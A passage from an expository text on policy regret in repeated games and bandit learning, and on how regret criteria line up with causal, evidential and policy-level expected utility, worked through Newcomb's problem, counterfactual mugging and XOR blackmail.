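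This proof uses a narrower policy regret, which replaces only the last $m$ actions in each round. This restriction makes no difference if the opponent remembers only $m$ rounds, but a learning opponent can react to a much longer history. Suppose the firms in the tax example learn slowly, and 40 million of business remains after years at 20 percent. Lowering the rate to 10 percent for a few years would bring in only about 4 million a year, rather than 8 million, because few firms would have returned. The town therefore has no regret in the narrower sense. It would still do better by keeping the rate at 10 percent permanently, since the firms would eventually learn to come back. The theorem removes the conflict by leaving such slow responses out of the comparison.

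When all players have sublinear external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions from which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action while the others carried on as before. The corresponding concept for policy regret is policy equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action, given how the others would respond.

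*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* defines a policy equilibrium for opponents that remember one round. It treats each player's choice as a function from the other player's last action to its own next one. A probability distribution over pairs of these functions produces a random sequence of joint actions. Let $\sigma$ be a long-run distribution of that sequence, and let $\sigma_a$ be a long-run distribution if player 1 always takes action $a$ while player 2 keeps its response functions. In a policy equilibrium, player 1's expected utility under $\sigma$ is at least as high as under $\sigma_a$ for every $a$, and the same condition holds for player 2 with the roles swapped.

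Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate with each other satisfy this definition. If one of them switched to constant defection, the other would copy it, and the defector's payoff would fall from 3 to 1. Their play is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because defecting against an opponent who kept cooperating would yield 5. When both players have sublinear policy regret, their play converges to the set of policy equilibria. That set includes every coarse correlated equilibrium, including mutual defection, so low policy regret allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't guarantee it.

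### Finding out how an opponent would have responded

An agent that knows the game can compute its external regret from a record of the opponent's moves. Policy regret also depends on how the opponent would have responded to actions the agent did not take, and no record contains those responses. To learn them, the agent has to try an action for long enough to see how the opponent responds.

No agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues consider an opponent that picks one action and watches whether the agent takes it in the first round. If so, the agent loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two actions, the opponent can pick one that the agent takes first with probability at least 1/2, so expected policy regret over $T$ rounds is at least $(T-1)/2$. External regret is zero, because the agent's actions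 after round one don't affect its losses.

An opponent can exploit Exp3 by running a copy of it and setting the loss from each action equal to the probability that the copy assigns to that action. Exp3's probabilities then drift toward equality, and with two actions it keeps losing about 1/2 per round. An agent that always played the same action would have driven the copy's probability for that action toward zero, and so its own average loss toward zero.

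If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the agent can solve the problem by repeating its actions. Arora and colleagues have an ordinary learning algorithm choose one action per block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$. The agent repeats that action for the whole block and then gives the algorithm the average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so it behaves as it would if the agent had always taken that action.

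Blocks of 100 rounds would work well against tit-for-tat. A block of defection after cooperation averages 1.04, because the agent gets 5 once and 1 in the other 99 rounds. A block of cooperation after defection averages 2.97. The learning algorithm compares these averages and comes to favor cooperation, although defecting would have scored higher against every recorded move.

If the underlying algorithm has external regret $R(J)$ over $J$ choices, the policy regret of the block version is at most

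$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term multiplies the algorithm's regret by the length of a block. The second covers the start of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to earlier actions, and the third covers leftover rounds at the end. Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. For Exp3, $R(J)$ grows like $\sqrt J$, so the best block length is proportional to $T^{1/3}$ and policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give blocks of about 100 rounds and a regret of around 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a rate of $\sqrt T$. The agent does not need to know $m$, although knowing it improves the bound. The method also works for a policy version of swap regret.

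### Why the rate is $T^{2/3}$

Arora and colleagues did not know whether another method could beat blocks. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no method can beat blocks by more than logarithmic factors when the agent sees only the losses from its own actions, a condition called bandit feedback. The lower bound holds even for a very mild kind of responsive opponent, which fixes a list of losses in advance and adds 1 to the total loss whenever the agent changes its action.

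In their construction, all actions share a loss that drifts randomly, except that one action's loss is always lower by about $T^{-1/3}$, which is 0.01 when $T$ is a million rounds. An agent that stays with one action sees only the drift, so it has to switch to learn which action is better. Because the difference is so small, it needs on the order of $T^{2/3}$ switches, which add on the order of $T^{2/3}$ to its loss. If it switches less often, it can't tell which action is better and loses an extra $T^{-1/3}$ or so in a large share of rounds, which also adds up to about $T^{2/3}$.

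If the opponent drew the shared loss afresh in each round, the agent could average many observations of one action, switch once, and average many of the other. An ordinary random walk prevents this, but its losses would stray far outside the usual range of 0 to 1, which an earlier proof by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, had to allow. Dekel and colleagues instead start each round's loss from that of an earlier round, which they find by writing the round's number in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0. Round 180, for instance, starts from round 176. Every loss is then the sum of at most about $\log_2 T$ random steps, so it very probably stays in range, and a long stay with one action still reveals little.

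Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the remaining logarithmic factor in November 2026. For $K$ actions and a long enough game, the best possible regret with switching costs is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}.$$

Plain blocks are therefore slightly inefficient. Gan's algorithm switches actions at random times within a block and compares average losses over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of the switch, so the rounds closest to the switch count the most. It also briefly tries other actions, more often after large losses.

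An agent with switching costs can avoid the slower rate by observing every action's loss in each round, because it knows the switching cost in advance and only the losses are unknown. This fails against an opponent that remembers two rounds. Such an opponent can impose each loss and switching cost one round late, so all of the agent's current actions have the same loss, and by observing them the agent learns only what its previous action incurred. The following rates, from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, omit logarithmic factors.

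| Opponent | Agent sees the loss of every action | Agent sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with a charge for switching | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers two rounds | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers everything | $T$ | $T$ |

These are worst cases. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, an agent with bandit feedback can keep its regret only slightly above $\sqrt T$, even when each switch adds to its loss.

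Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2019), in *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs*, study agents that see the losses of related actions as well as the one they took, such as a bank that learns about similar credit cards from the one it offers. Regret still grows as $T^{2/3}$ unless every action reveals the losses of all the others, but it depends less on the number of actions, because the agent can explore using a small set of actions that together reveal the rest. They obtain a similar bound for policy regret when the feedback includes some of the opponent's counterfactual responses.

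### Opponents that respond to policies

Nguyen-Tang and Arora study opponents that respond to the agent's recent policies in a Markov game. Each episode of the game has several steps, and at each step the actions of both sides determine the reward and the next state. An opponent with a memory of zero ignores the agent, while an opponent with a memory of one responds to the agent's current policy.

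Limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough, because even an opponent that ignores the agent can make learning take exponentially many episodes by changing its policy arbitrarily between episodes. If the opponent instead has a memory of one and always applies the same response function, the agent could treat each of its own policies as a separate action and try them all. In the worst case it can do little better than this, because the opponent's response to one policy may give no information about its response to another. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, and regret can grow linearly until the number of episodes is comparable to that number.

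Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two of the agent's policies agree in a given state at a given step, the opponent's responses to them agree there too. The agent can then learn about many policies from one experience, and policy regret grows like $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. For memories longer than one, the bound also gets worse if some states are rarely reached. The rate can be better than $T^{2/3}$ because the response function never changes, whereas the opponents in the previous lower bound could vary the losses from round to round.

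Consistency excludes many opponents that plan ahead. For example, a burglar's decision at the front door depends on whether there is an alarm further inside, so two security policies that treat the door identically can lead the burglar to act differently at the door. An opponent that best-responds over a whole episode will often be inconsistent. The efficient algorithms therefore do not cover Stackelberg regret in general, even though it is a special case of policy regret.

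Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, replaces consistency with smoothness and lets the agent see only signals about the state. The opponent has a fixed response function with a memory of $m$ policies. Its behavior may change only slightly if the agent's policy, as estimated from the opponent's own observations, changes slightly. A short run of the agent's observations must also be enough to distinguish between rival models of the world. Under these and some technical assumptions, policy regret is at most about

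$$H\sqrt{\beta\,d\,T}+mH\log T,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ measures how many different policies the agent may have to try before its models predict well, and $\beta$ measures the uncertainty in fitting those models. Arora also proves a lower bound proportional to $\sqrt{dT}$, even if the agent sees the state and the opponent never responds. In its dependence on $T$, an opponent that responds smoothly is therefore no harder to learn about than an ordinary unknown environment.

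The algorithm is related to the block method. It picks the policy that looks best under the most favorable model still compatible with the data, and discards the first $m-1$ episodes while the opponent adjusts. It then keeps the policy for up to twice as many episodes as the previous limit, stopping early if the results contradict the model. Without this check, the agent could use a policy chosen from a false model for a constant fraction of all episodes.

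The bound is stated in episodes and doesn't include computing time, which could be enormous because the algorithm searches over all policies and models together. The constant $d$ can also be large. If each side can receive ten different signals and the agent needs three observations to tell models apart, the bound on $d$ contains a factor of a million. Exact best responders can violate the smoothness assumption, because a tiny change in the agent's probabilities may make them switch actions.

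### Comparing with strategies that react

The benchmarks so far have mostly been fixed actions. A fixed action is a poor standard when the best reply to an opponent is itself a reaction, as it is against someone who cooperates only with players who retaliate. Liu and colleagues propose Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the agent with other strategies that may depend on the history of play and change over time. If $\pi$ is the agent's sequence of strategies, $\rho$ the opponents' and $J_T$ the agent's total expected utility, it is

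$$\max_{\hat\pi\in C}J_T(\hat\pi,\rho)-J_T(\pi,\rho).$$

The opponents' strategies $\rho$ stay fixed as functions of the history, so their moves change when the agent's do. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have sublinear regret by this measure, even though their external regret is linear.

The set $C$ of comparison strategies must be limited. Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear regret is impossible if the strategies in $C$ may change arbitrarily fast, or if either those strategies or the opponents have perfect memory. Limiting how many rounds a player remembers isn't sufficient, because players can use their own moves as a record of earlier rounds. For example, a player that cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the previous round remembers just one round, but a single defection by either side makes it defect forever, because each time it defects, it must defect again in the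 next round.

Liu and colleagues therefore require that older rounds influence a player's actions less. If two histories share their last $L$ rounds, the player's probability of taking any given action may differ between them by at most a factor of $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. This condition excludes tit-for-tat itself, which cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others.

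One of their algorithms minimizes a simplified, local regret, which changes the agent's strategy in one round at a time. With two players, its guarantee requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8. Histories with nothing in common can then change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 8/7, so an opponent with two actions can vary its probability of cooperating by no more than 1/15. For the prisoner's dilemma, the bound on regret per round is roughly

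$$4^{m+1}\sqrt{P_T/T}+(5\gamma)^{m+1},$$

where $m+1$ is the number of rounds the algorithm takes into account and $P_T$ limits how much the alternatives change. At $\gamma=1/8$, the second term falls below 0.01 once the algorithm uses ten rounds. The factor in the first term is then about a million, so even with $P_T=1$ and constants left aside, that term needs around $10^{16}$ rounds to become equally small.

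A second algorithm minimizes Repeated Policy Regret directly and allows much stronger reactions. Players may respond sharply to a limited number of recent rounds, provided that they take every action with some minimum probability and that the opponents' strategies change slowly. Tit-for-tat with occasional random errors qualifies, and the errors also prevent retaliation from lasting forever. To bring regret per round below $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to $\Delta_T/\epsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta_T$ is the total change in the opponents' strategies and the alternatives. If $\Delta_T$ stays bounded, total regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, somewhat faster than the $T^{2/3}$ of the block method, which competes only with fixed actions.

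Liu and colleagues also tested the local version in the stag hunt, a two-player game. Each player gets 1 if both hunt a stag and 0.5 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, players that minimized local regret tended toward the better equilibrium, where both hunt the stag.

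## What expected utility holds fixed: causal, evidential and policy-level versions

A student who wants to pass an exam but dislikes studying is deciding whether to study. The student draws up a table with the exam result as the state.

| Act | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student concludes that studying is pointless because not studying is better whether they pass or fail. This ignores the effect of studying on the result. The student has a 90 percent chance of passing after studying and a 20 percent chance otherwise, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Using external regret against a tit-for-tat opponent involves the same mistake, because it treats the opponent's moves as fixed when they depend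 on the agent's earlier moves.

Expected utility avoids the mistake if the probabilities of the states change with the act. But an act can be connected with a state without causing it, as in Newcomb's problem, and theories of expected utility differ over which connections the probabilities should reflect.

### Causal and evidential expected utility

Evidential expected utility treats the act as news. The agent supposes that it has learned it will take act $a$, revises its beliefs as it would after any other evidence, and averages the utilities:

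$$EU_e(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s).$$

Causal expected utility treats the act as an intervention. The agent supposes that it takes $a$ while everything the act cannot influence stays as it is:

$$EU_c(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid do(a))\,u(a,s).$$

The notation $do(a)$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act directly and ignoring whatever would normally have led to it, so the act gives no information about its own causes.

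We make the same distinction in everyday speech. Schwarz asks us to suppose that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If Germany *had* built them, Hitler would probably have used them. But if we learned that Germany *did* build them, we would conclude that something such as sabotage had prevented their use, because we know they were never used.

For the student, both formulas give 0.1 and −0.6, because studying is correlated with passing only by causing it. The formulas disagree when the correlation has another source. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking adds 1 to utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 80 percent for people who smoke and 20 percent for people who do not. Evidential expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. Causal expected utility is higher by 1 for smoking, because giving up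 cigarettes does not change a person's genes.

Defenders of evidential expected utility reply that the gene works through a desire the agent can feel. Once the agent has noticed the desire, acting on it provides no further evidence about the gene, so the evidential calculation also favors smoking. This "tickle defense" requires the agent to know its own motives well enough to detect the gene's effect on them.

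Savage's framework does not settle whether to use the causal or the evidential formula. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the framework takes the probabilities of outcomes given each act as an input, and either formula can supply them.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis gave causal expected utility a form that makes the comparison with regret easier:

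$$U(a)=\sum_K P(K)\,V(a,K).$$

Each $K$ is a dependency hypothesis, a "maximally specific proposition" about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present actions (Lewis, quoted in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*). $V(a,K)$ is the value of taking act $a$ if $K$ is true. The agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true, so $P(K)$ is the same for every act.

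If studying never makes anyone fail, the student has three dependency hypotheses to consider.

| Dependency hypothesis | Probability | Study | Don't study | Regret of studying | Regret of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Would pass only by studying | 0.7 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Would fail either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

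Not studying no longer dominates studying. Expected utility and expected regret add up to 1.5 for both acts, so the act with the higher expected utility again has the lower expected regret. A dependency hypothesis is in effect a response function for single acts, restricted to what the acts cause. Newcomb's problem has only two dependency hypotheses, one with the closed box full and one with it empty.

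Earlier versions of causal decision theory, including Gibbard and Harper's, assumed that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of what goes wrong when there is no such fact. Someone offers to sell, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. These versions of the theory then give both a probability of zero, so they value buying the bet at $0. Lewis instead let dependency hypotheses specify the chances of outcomes, which gives the correct value of −$99.50.

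### Judging the whole policy

Policy-level expected utility scores a policy before the agent has observed anything. If $f$ is a response function and $U(\pi,f)$ is the expected utility of the outcomes that $f$ produces for policy $\pi$, then

$$EU_p(\pi)=\sum_f p(f)\,U(\pi,f).$$

In the policy-level version, the agent supposes that it has a different policy and that the environment responds to it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) formalizes this response as a "dependence function", which takes the agent's probabilities of acting and returns the probabilities of everything in the environment that depends on them. For example, a predictor might flip a coin, fill the closed box at random after heads, and after tails simulate the agent and copy its choice. If the agent one-boxes with probability $q$, the box is full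 with probability $0.25+0.5q$. Always one-boxing then has an expected payoff of $750,000, and always two-boxing $251,000.

Scoring policies also gives an answer in problems where every act looks wrong. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, imagines a predictor that knows the probability the agent assigns to taking each of $n$ boxes, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most $1/n$. The agent therefore wins with probability at most $1/n$, and whenever it takes an empty box, another would have been better. If the agent randomizes, its policy sets these probabilities. With ten boxes, choosing uniformly wins 10 percent of the time and no policy can do better, so it is optimal even though the agent usually takes an empty box.

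Planning ahead does not by itself turn causal expected utility into the policy-level version. Everitt and colleagues study a model in which a hidden fact influences both what the agent does and what it observes. They prove that intervening on the agent's whole future policy gives the same predictions as intervening on its next action, because the later interventions provide no evidence about the hidden fact. A causal agent can change the prediction by planning only if it chooses its policy before the predictor gathers its information. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any time after birth would still two-box.

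Evidential expected utility, by contrast, has two sequential versions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole policy as evidence. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people want to pet kittens, and a doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. An agent that conditions on its whole policy takes its policy of refusing to pet kittens as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action goes to the doctor. An agent that maximizes policy-level expected utility also goes if, under the response function, changing the policy doesn't affect whether it has the parasite, as long as the treatment is worth the fee at the original risk of infection.

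An agent can sometimes reach the policy-level answer by causal reasoning if it is unsure where it is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem always simulates the agent, and the agent considers itself equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. One-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, while one-boxing in reality costs $1,000. The causal expected utility of one-boxing is therefore higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Cooper and colleagues extend this to every problem in which the dependence function is differentiable, even if nobody runs a simulation. With suitable beliefs about where the agent is, causal reasoning always permits the best policies, though it may also permit worse ones. The method can fail when a tiny change in the agent's action probabilities makes the environment's response jump.

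### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent learns that a policy has not paid off before having to carry it out. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. (Nesov's post reverses heads and tails.) The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads.

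| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is better by $4,950 in expectation. After heads, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Causal and evidential expected utility both favor refusing at that point, since the agent already knows how the coin landed and its choice neither causes the result nor gives further evidence about it. External regret also favors refusing, because paying on the recorded toss of heads left the agent $100 poorer.

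Policy regret compares the two policies under each result of the toss. The paying policy falls short by $100 after heads and has no regret after tails, so its expected policy regret is $50. Refusing falls short only after tails, by $10,000, which gives an expected policy regret of $5,000. The difference is again $4,950. But if the agent updates on the coin landing heads, the expected policy regret becomes $100 for paying and zero for refusing. An agent that minimizes policy regret must therefore still decide whether to use the probabilities it had before the toss or the ones it has now.

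The value of paying also depends on which other predictors the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If the agent meets the second predictor with probability $p$ and the first with probability $1-p$, then paying is worth $4950(1-p)$ dollars and refusing is worth $10000p$. Paying is the better policy only if $p$ is below about 33 percent. An agent that never updates keeps using this $p$ even after the first predictor appears.

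### XOR blackmail

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a problem called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites that would cost $1,000,000 in damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter from it. The predictor sends the letter if either the house has termites or the homeowner would pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR). The letter explains all this and asks for the $1,000.

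Suppose that the chance of termites is 1 percent and that the predictor never makes mistakes.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy by $990. Levinstein and Soares count the $1,000 as lost even when no letter comes, which would bring the expected loss for the paying policy to $11,000, but refusing is still better.

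Once the letter has arrived, evidential expected utility favors paying, even though paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Given the letter, an agent that pays certainly has a termite-free house and loses $1,000, while one that refuses certainly has termites and loses $1,000,000. Before any letter arrives, the same agent prefers a policy of refusing, because its policy is not evidence about termites.

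Causal expected utility favors refusing, because paying costs $1,000 whether or not there are termites. External regret also treats the infestation as given, so paying has a regret of $1,000 and refusing has none. Policy regret favors refusing too, because refusing does as well as paying when there are termites and $1,000 better when there are none. The chance of no termites is 99%, so the expected policy regret of paying is $990.

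The table below shows which choice each criterion favors. Causal and evidential expected utility are calculated at the moment of choice, while the two policy-level criteria use probabilities from before the toss or the letter.

| Criterion | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal expected utility | Take both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| External regret | Take both boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
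| Evidential expected utility | Take one box | Refuse | Pay |
| Policy-level expected utility | Take one box | Pay | Refuse |
| Policy regret | Take one box | Pay | Refuse |

Each of the two regret criteria agrees with the form of expected utility that makes the same supposition, and neither matches evidential expected utility. The two regret criteria therefore disagree with each other, as do the three utility criteria, so the dispute is not simply between regret and utility.

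### Functional and updateless decision theory

Two decision theories make the policy-level supposition their basic rule. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduced, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Levinstein and Soares write the expected utility of an act as

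$$\sum_s P(s\mid do(\text{algorithm outputs }a))\,u(a,s).$$

The policy-level formula resembles the causal one, but it intervenes on the output of the agent's algorithm instead of on the act. Anything else that depends on that output changes too, including an accurate prediction made years earlier. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes with the output, so the agent takes one box. In XOR blackmail, the output affects whether the letter is sent but not whether there are termites, so the agent refuses to pay.

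Functional decision theory does not count every correlation. Suppose that 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed agent's algorithm does not influence the agent's eye color, so the theory recommends taking both boxes.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent choose a complete policy using its original prior and follow that policy whatever the agent observes. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays the $100 because its decision can influence what happens after both heads and tails, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains.

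MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that such theories can recommend an act that the agent knows to be disastrous. In his example, the agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because it forecast that the agent would take the right one. If it had forecast that the agent would take the left box, it would have put no bomb in either. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never face a predictor again.

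Functional decision theory recommends the left box. The policy of taking it saves $100 almost every time and leads to death with a probability of only $10^{-24}$, so it has the higher policy-level expected utility unless the agent values its life at more than about $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill considers this absurd for someone who can see the bomb. He proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of the state and of each act's outcome should take the act with the highest utility. Paying in counterfactual mugging also violates this principle, although the agent loses only $100.

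Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection about ordinary blackmail. The victim can escape ruin by paying $1, but functional decision theory recommends refusing because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz replies that not being blackmailed is no longer an option, though he concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. An agent already facing the blackmailer does better by paying, while an agent known to refuse may rarely meet one, so whether functional agents get more utility depends on whether the comparison holds the situation fixed. Schwarz would rather build a causal agent with a sense of pride, whose different utilities would make it prefer ruin to giving in and so also deter blackmailers.

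In another of Schwarz's cases, having children would make a man's life miserable, but his father faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. It therefore recommends having them, although his choice has no effect on his father's. An agent that varied only its own policy would hold the father's choice fixed and remain childless. Functional decision theory can thus differ from policy-level expected utility because it also varies the choices of other people who use the same algorithm.

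It is also unclear what it means to suppose that an algorithm has a different output. The output is a mathematical fact, so this is like supposing that 2 + 2 equals 5. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the closed box contains a round square. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none might compute different answers, or it might use the sign to mean "positive". Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they have no full theory of impossible suppositions or of similarity between algorithms.

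Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, answers part of this problem. Most people do not know which algorithm they use. They can suppose that their algorithm, whichever it is, recommends one-boxing, and this is possible because they could have had a different algorithm. The problem remains for an agent that is certain of its algorithm and would stay certain whatever the output, as an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be. Here Kocurek points to existing theories of impossible suppositions, including one that treats them as temporary changes in what words mean. He considers the problem solvable but leaves open how an agent should choose among the possible reinterpretations.

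Kocurek favors causal decision theory and sets the bomb and blackmail cases aside. His reply makes functional decision theory easier to state without making its recommendations more attractive. The reply also does not settle whether a predictor that relies on someone's nationality, as in another of MacAskill's examples, is responding to that person's algorithm.

### How the equivalence returns

The proof that minimizing expected regret also maximizes expected utility failed in Newcomb's problem, but it works again if the agent's uncertainty is about response functions.

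Suppose that the agent has a prior $p(f)$ over response functions, and that this prior is the same whichever policy the agent adopts. Let $B(f)$ be the highest utility that any policy could achieve under $f$. The policy regret of $\pi$ under $f$ is $B(f)-U(\pi,f)$, and its expected value is

$$\sum_f p(f)\,[B(f)-U(\pi,f)]$$
$$=\sum_f p(f)\,B(f)-EU_p(\pi).$$

The first term of the last line does not depend on $\pi$, so minimizing expected policy regret is equivalent to maximizing policy-level expected utility. If one policy has higher expected utility than another, its expected regret is lower by the same amount. The proof also covers benchmarks weaker than the best policy, such as the best fixed action, as long as the benchmark depends only on $f$. It does not cover external regret, whose benchmark also depends on the agent's actual policy.

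For example, an agent might believe that its opponent in a long prisoner's dilemma plays tit-for-tat with probability 3/4 and cooperates unconditionally with probability 1/4. The following figures are averages per round over a very long game. The third policy defects once, then cooperates for the rest of the game if the opponent retaliates and keeps defecting otherwise.

| Policy | Utility against tit-for-tat | Utility against unconditional cooperator | Expected utility | Expected policy regret | Expected external regret |
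|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Test once, then adapt | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Expected utility and expected policy regret add up to 3.5 in every row. Permanent defection has the lowest external regret of the three, but also the lowest expected utility.

The equivalence fails if the agent's probabilities for the response functions depend on its policy. In XOR blackmail, these probabilities are independent of the policy before the letter arrives but not after. Given the letter, a payer is certain that there are no termites, so it expects to lose $1,000 and has a policy regret of $1,000. A refuser is certain that there are termites and expects to lose $1,000,000, but it has no policy regret because paying would not have helped. Conditional expected utility therefore favors paying, while regret minimization favors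 refusing. The two criteria also disagree in Newcomb's problem, but many people who would take one box there would refuse to pay here.

In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads just as often for agents who pay as for agents who refuse. The equivalence therefore still holds after the agent learns the result, but both recommendations reverse. The proof gives no reason to prefer the probabilities from before the agent learns the result to those from after.

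An agent can always restore the equivalence by moving the dependence out of the prior and into the response function. In the smoking example, it could treat the gene as fixed whatever its policy, and then smoking has higher expected utility and lower expected regret. It could instead use a response function under which smokers have an 80 percent chance of cancer and others 20 percent, and then not smoking is better by 5 on both measures. The algebra is correct under both descriptions, so it cannot be used to decide which one is right.

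Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists disagree about which facts the agent may treat as independent of its choice. A causal theorist lets only the effects of the choice vary. A functional decision theorist also varies whatever depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, while an evidential theorist varies everything that the choice is evidence about. If any of them minimized expected regret against a benchmark that does not vary with the choice, they would make the same choices as they would by maximizing expected utility.

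### Which regret goes with which expected utility

| What the agent supposes | Expected utility | Regret | Where the match is inexact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act changes and what it cannot influence stays | Causal | External regret | In repeated play, external regret also holds fixed the opponent's reactions to earlier actions, which the agent does cause |
| The same, considered separately for each action the agent takes | Causal, using the agent's beliefs when it is about to take that action | Swap regret | Swap regret uses the opponent's recorded moves in place of beliefs, and also ignores its reactions |
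| The agent learns of the act as news | Evidential | Expected regret with conditional probabilities | The benchmark changes with the act, so the two can favor opposite acts |
| The policy changes and the environment responds | Policy-level | Policy regret, including Stackelberg regret | The prior must not depend on the policy, and versions that replace only the last few actions miss slow responses |

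External regret matches causal expected utility exactly in a single choice, or in repeated play against an oblivious opponent, if the agent averages the regret over its beliefs about the opponent's moves. The two differ against tit-for-tat, because causal expected utility includes the later cooperation that the agent's own cooperation brings about, and external regret does not. A learner that defects forever therefore ignores effects that every decision theorist would count, which is a different mistake from the causal theorist's choice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, if that choice is a mistake at all.

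Learning algorithms usually have no prior. Their guarantees limit regret under every response function in some class, so they also limit expected regret under any prior over that class. Over a long enough game, a learner with sublinear policy regret therefore does nearly as well per round as an expected-utility maximizer restricted to the same comparison policies, whatever the maximizer's prior. The reverse does not hold, because a policy with low expected regret can still have very high regret under a response function that the prior makes improbable. Minimax regret does not discount that case for being improbable, so it does not correspond exactly to any of the three kinds of expected utility. Neither do infra-Bayesian methods, which replace the single prior with a set of possibilities.

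## Foreseeable regret: ratifiable and unstable choices

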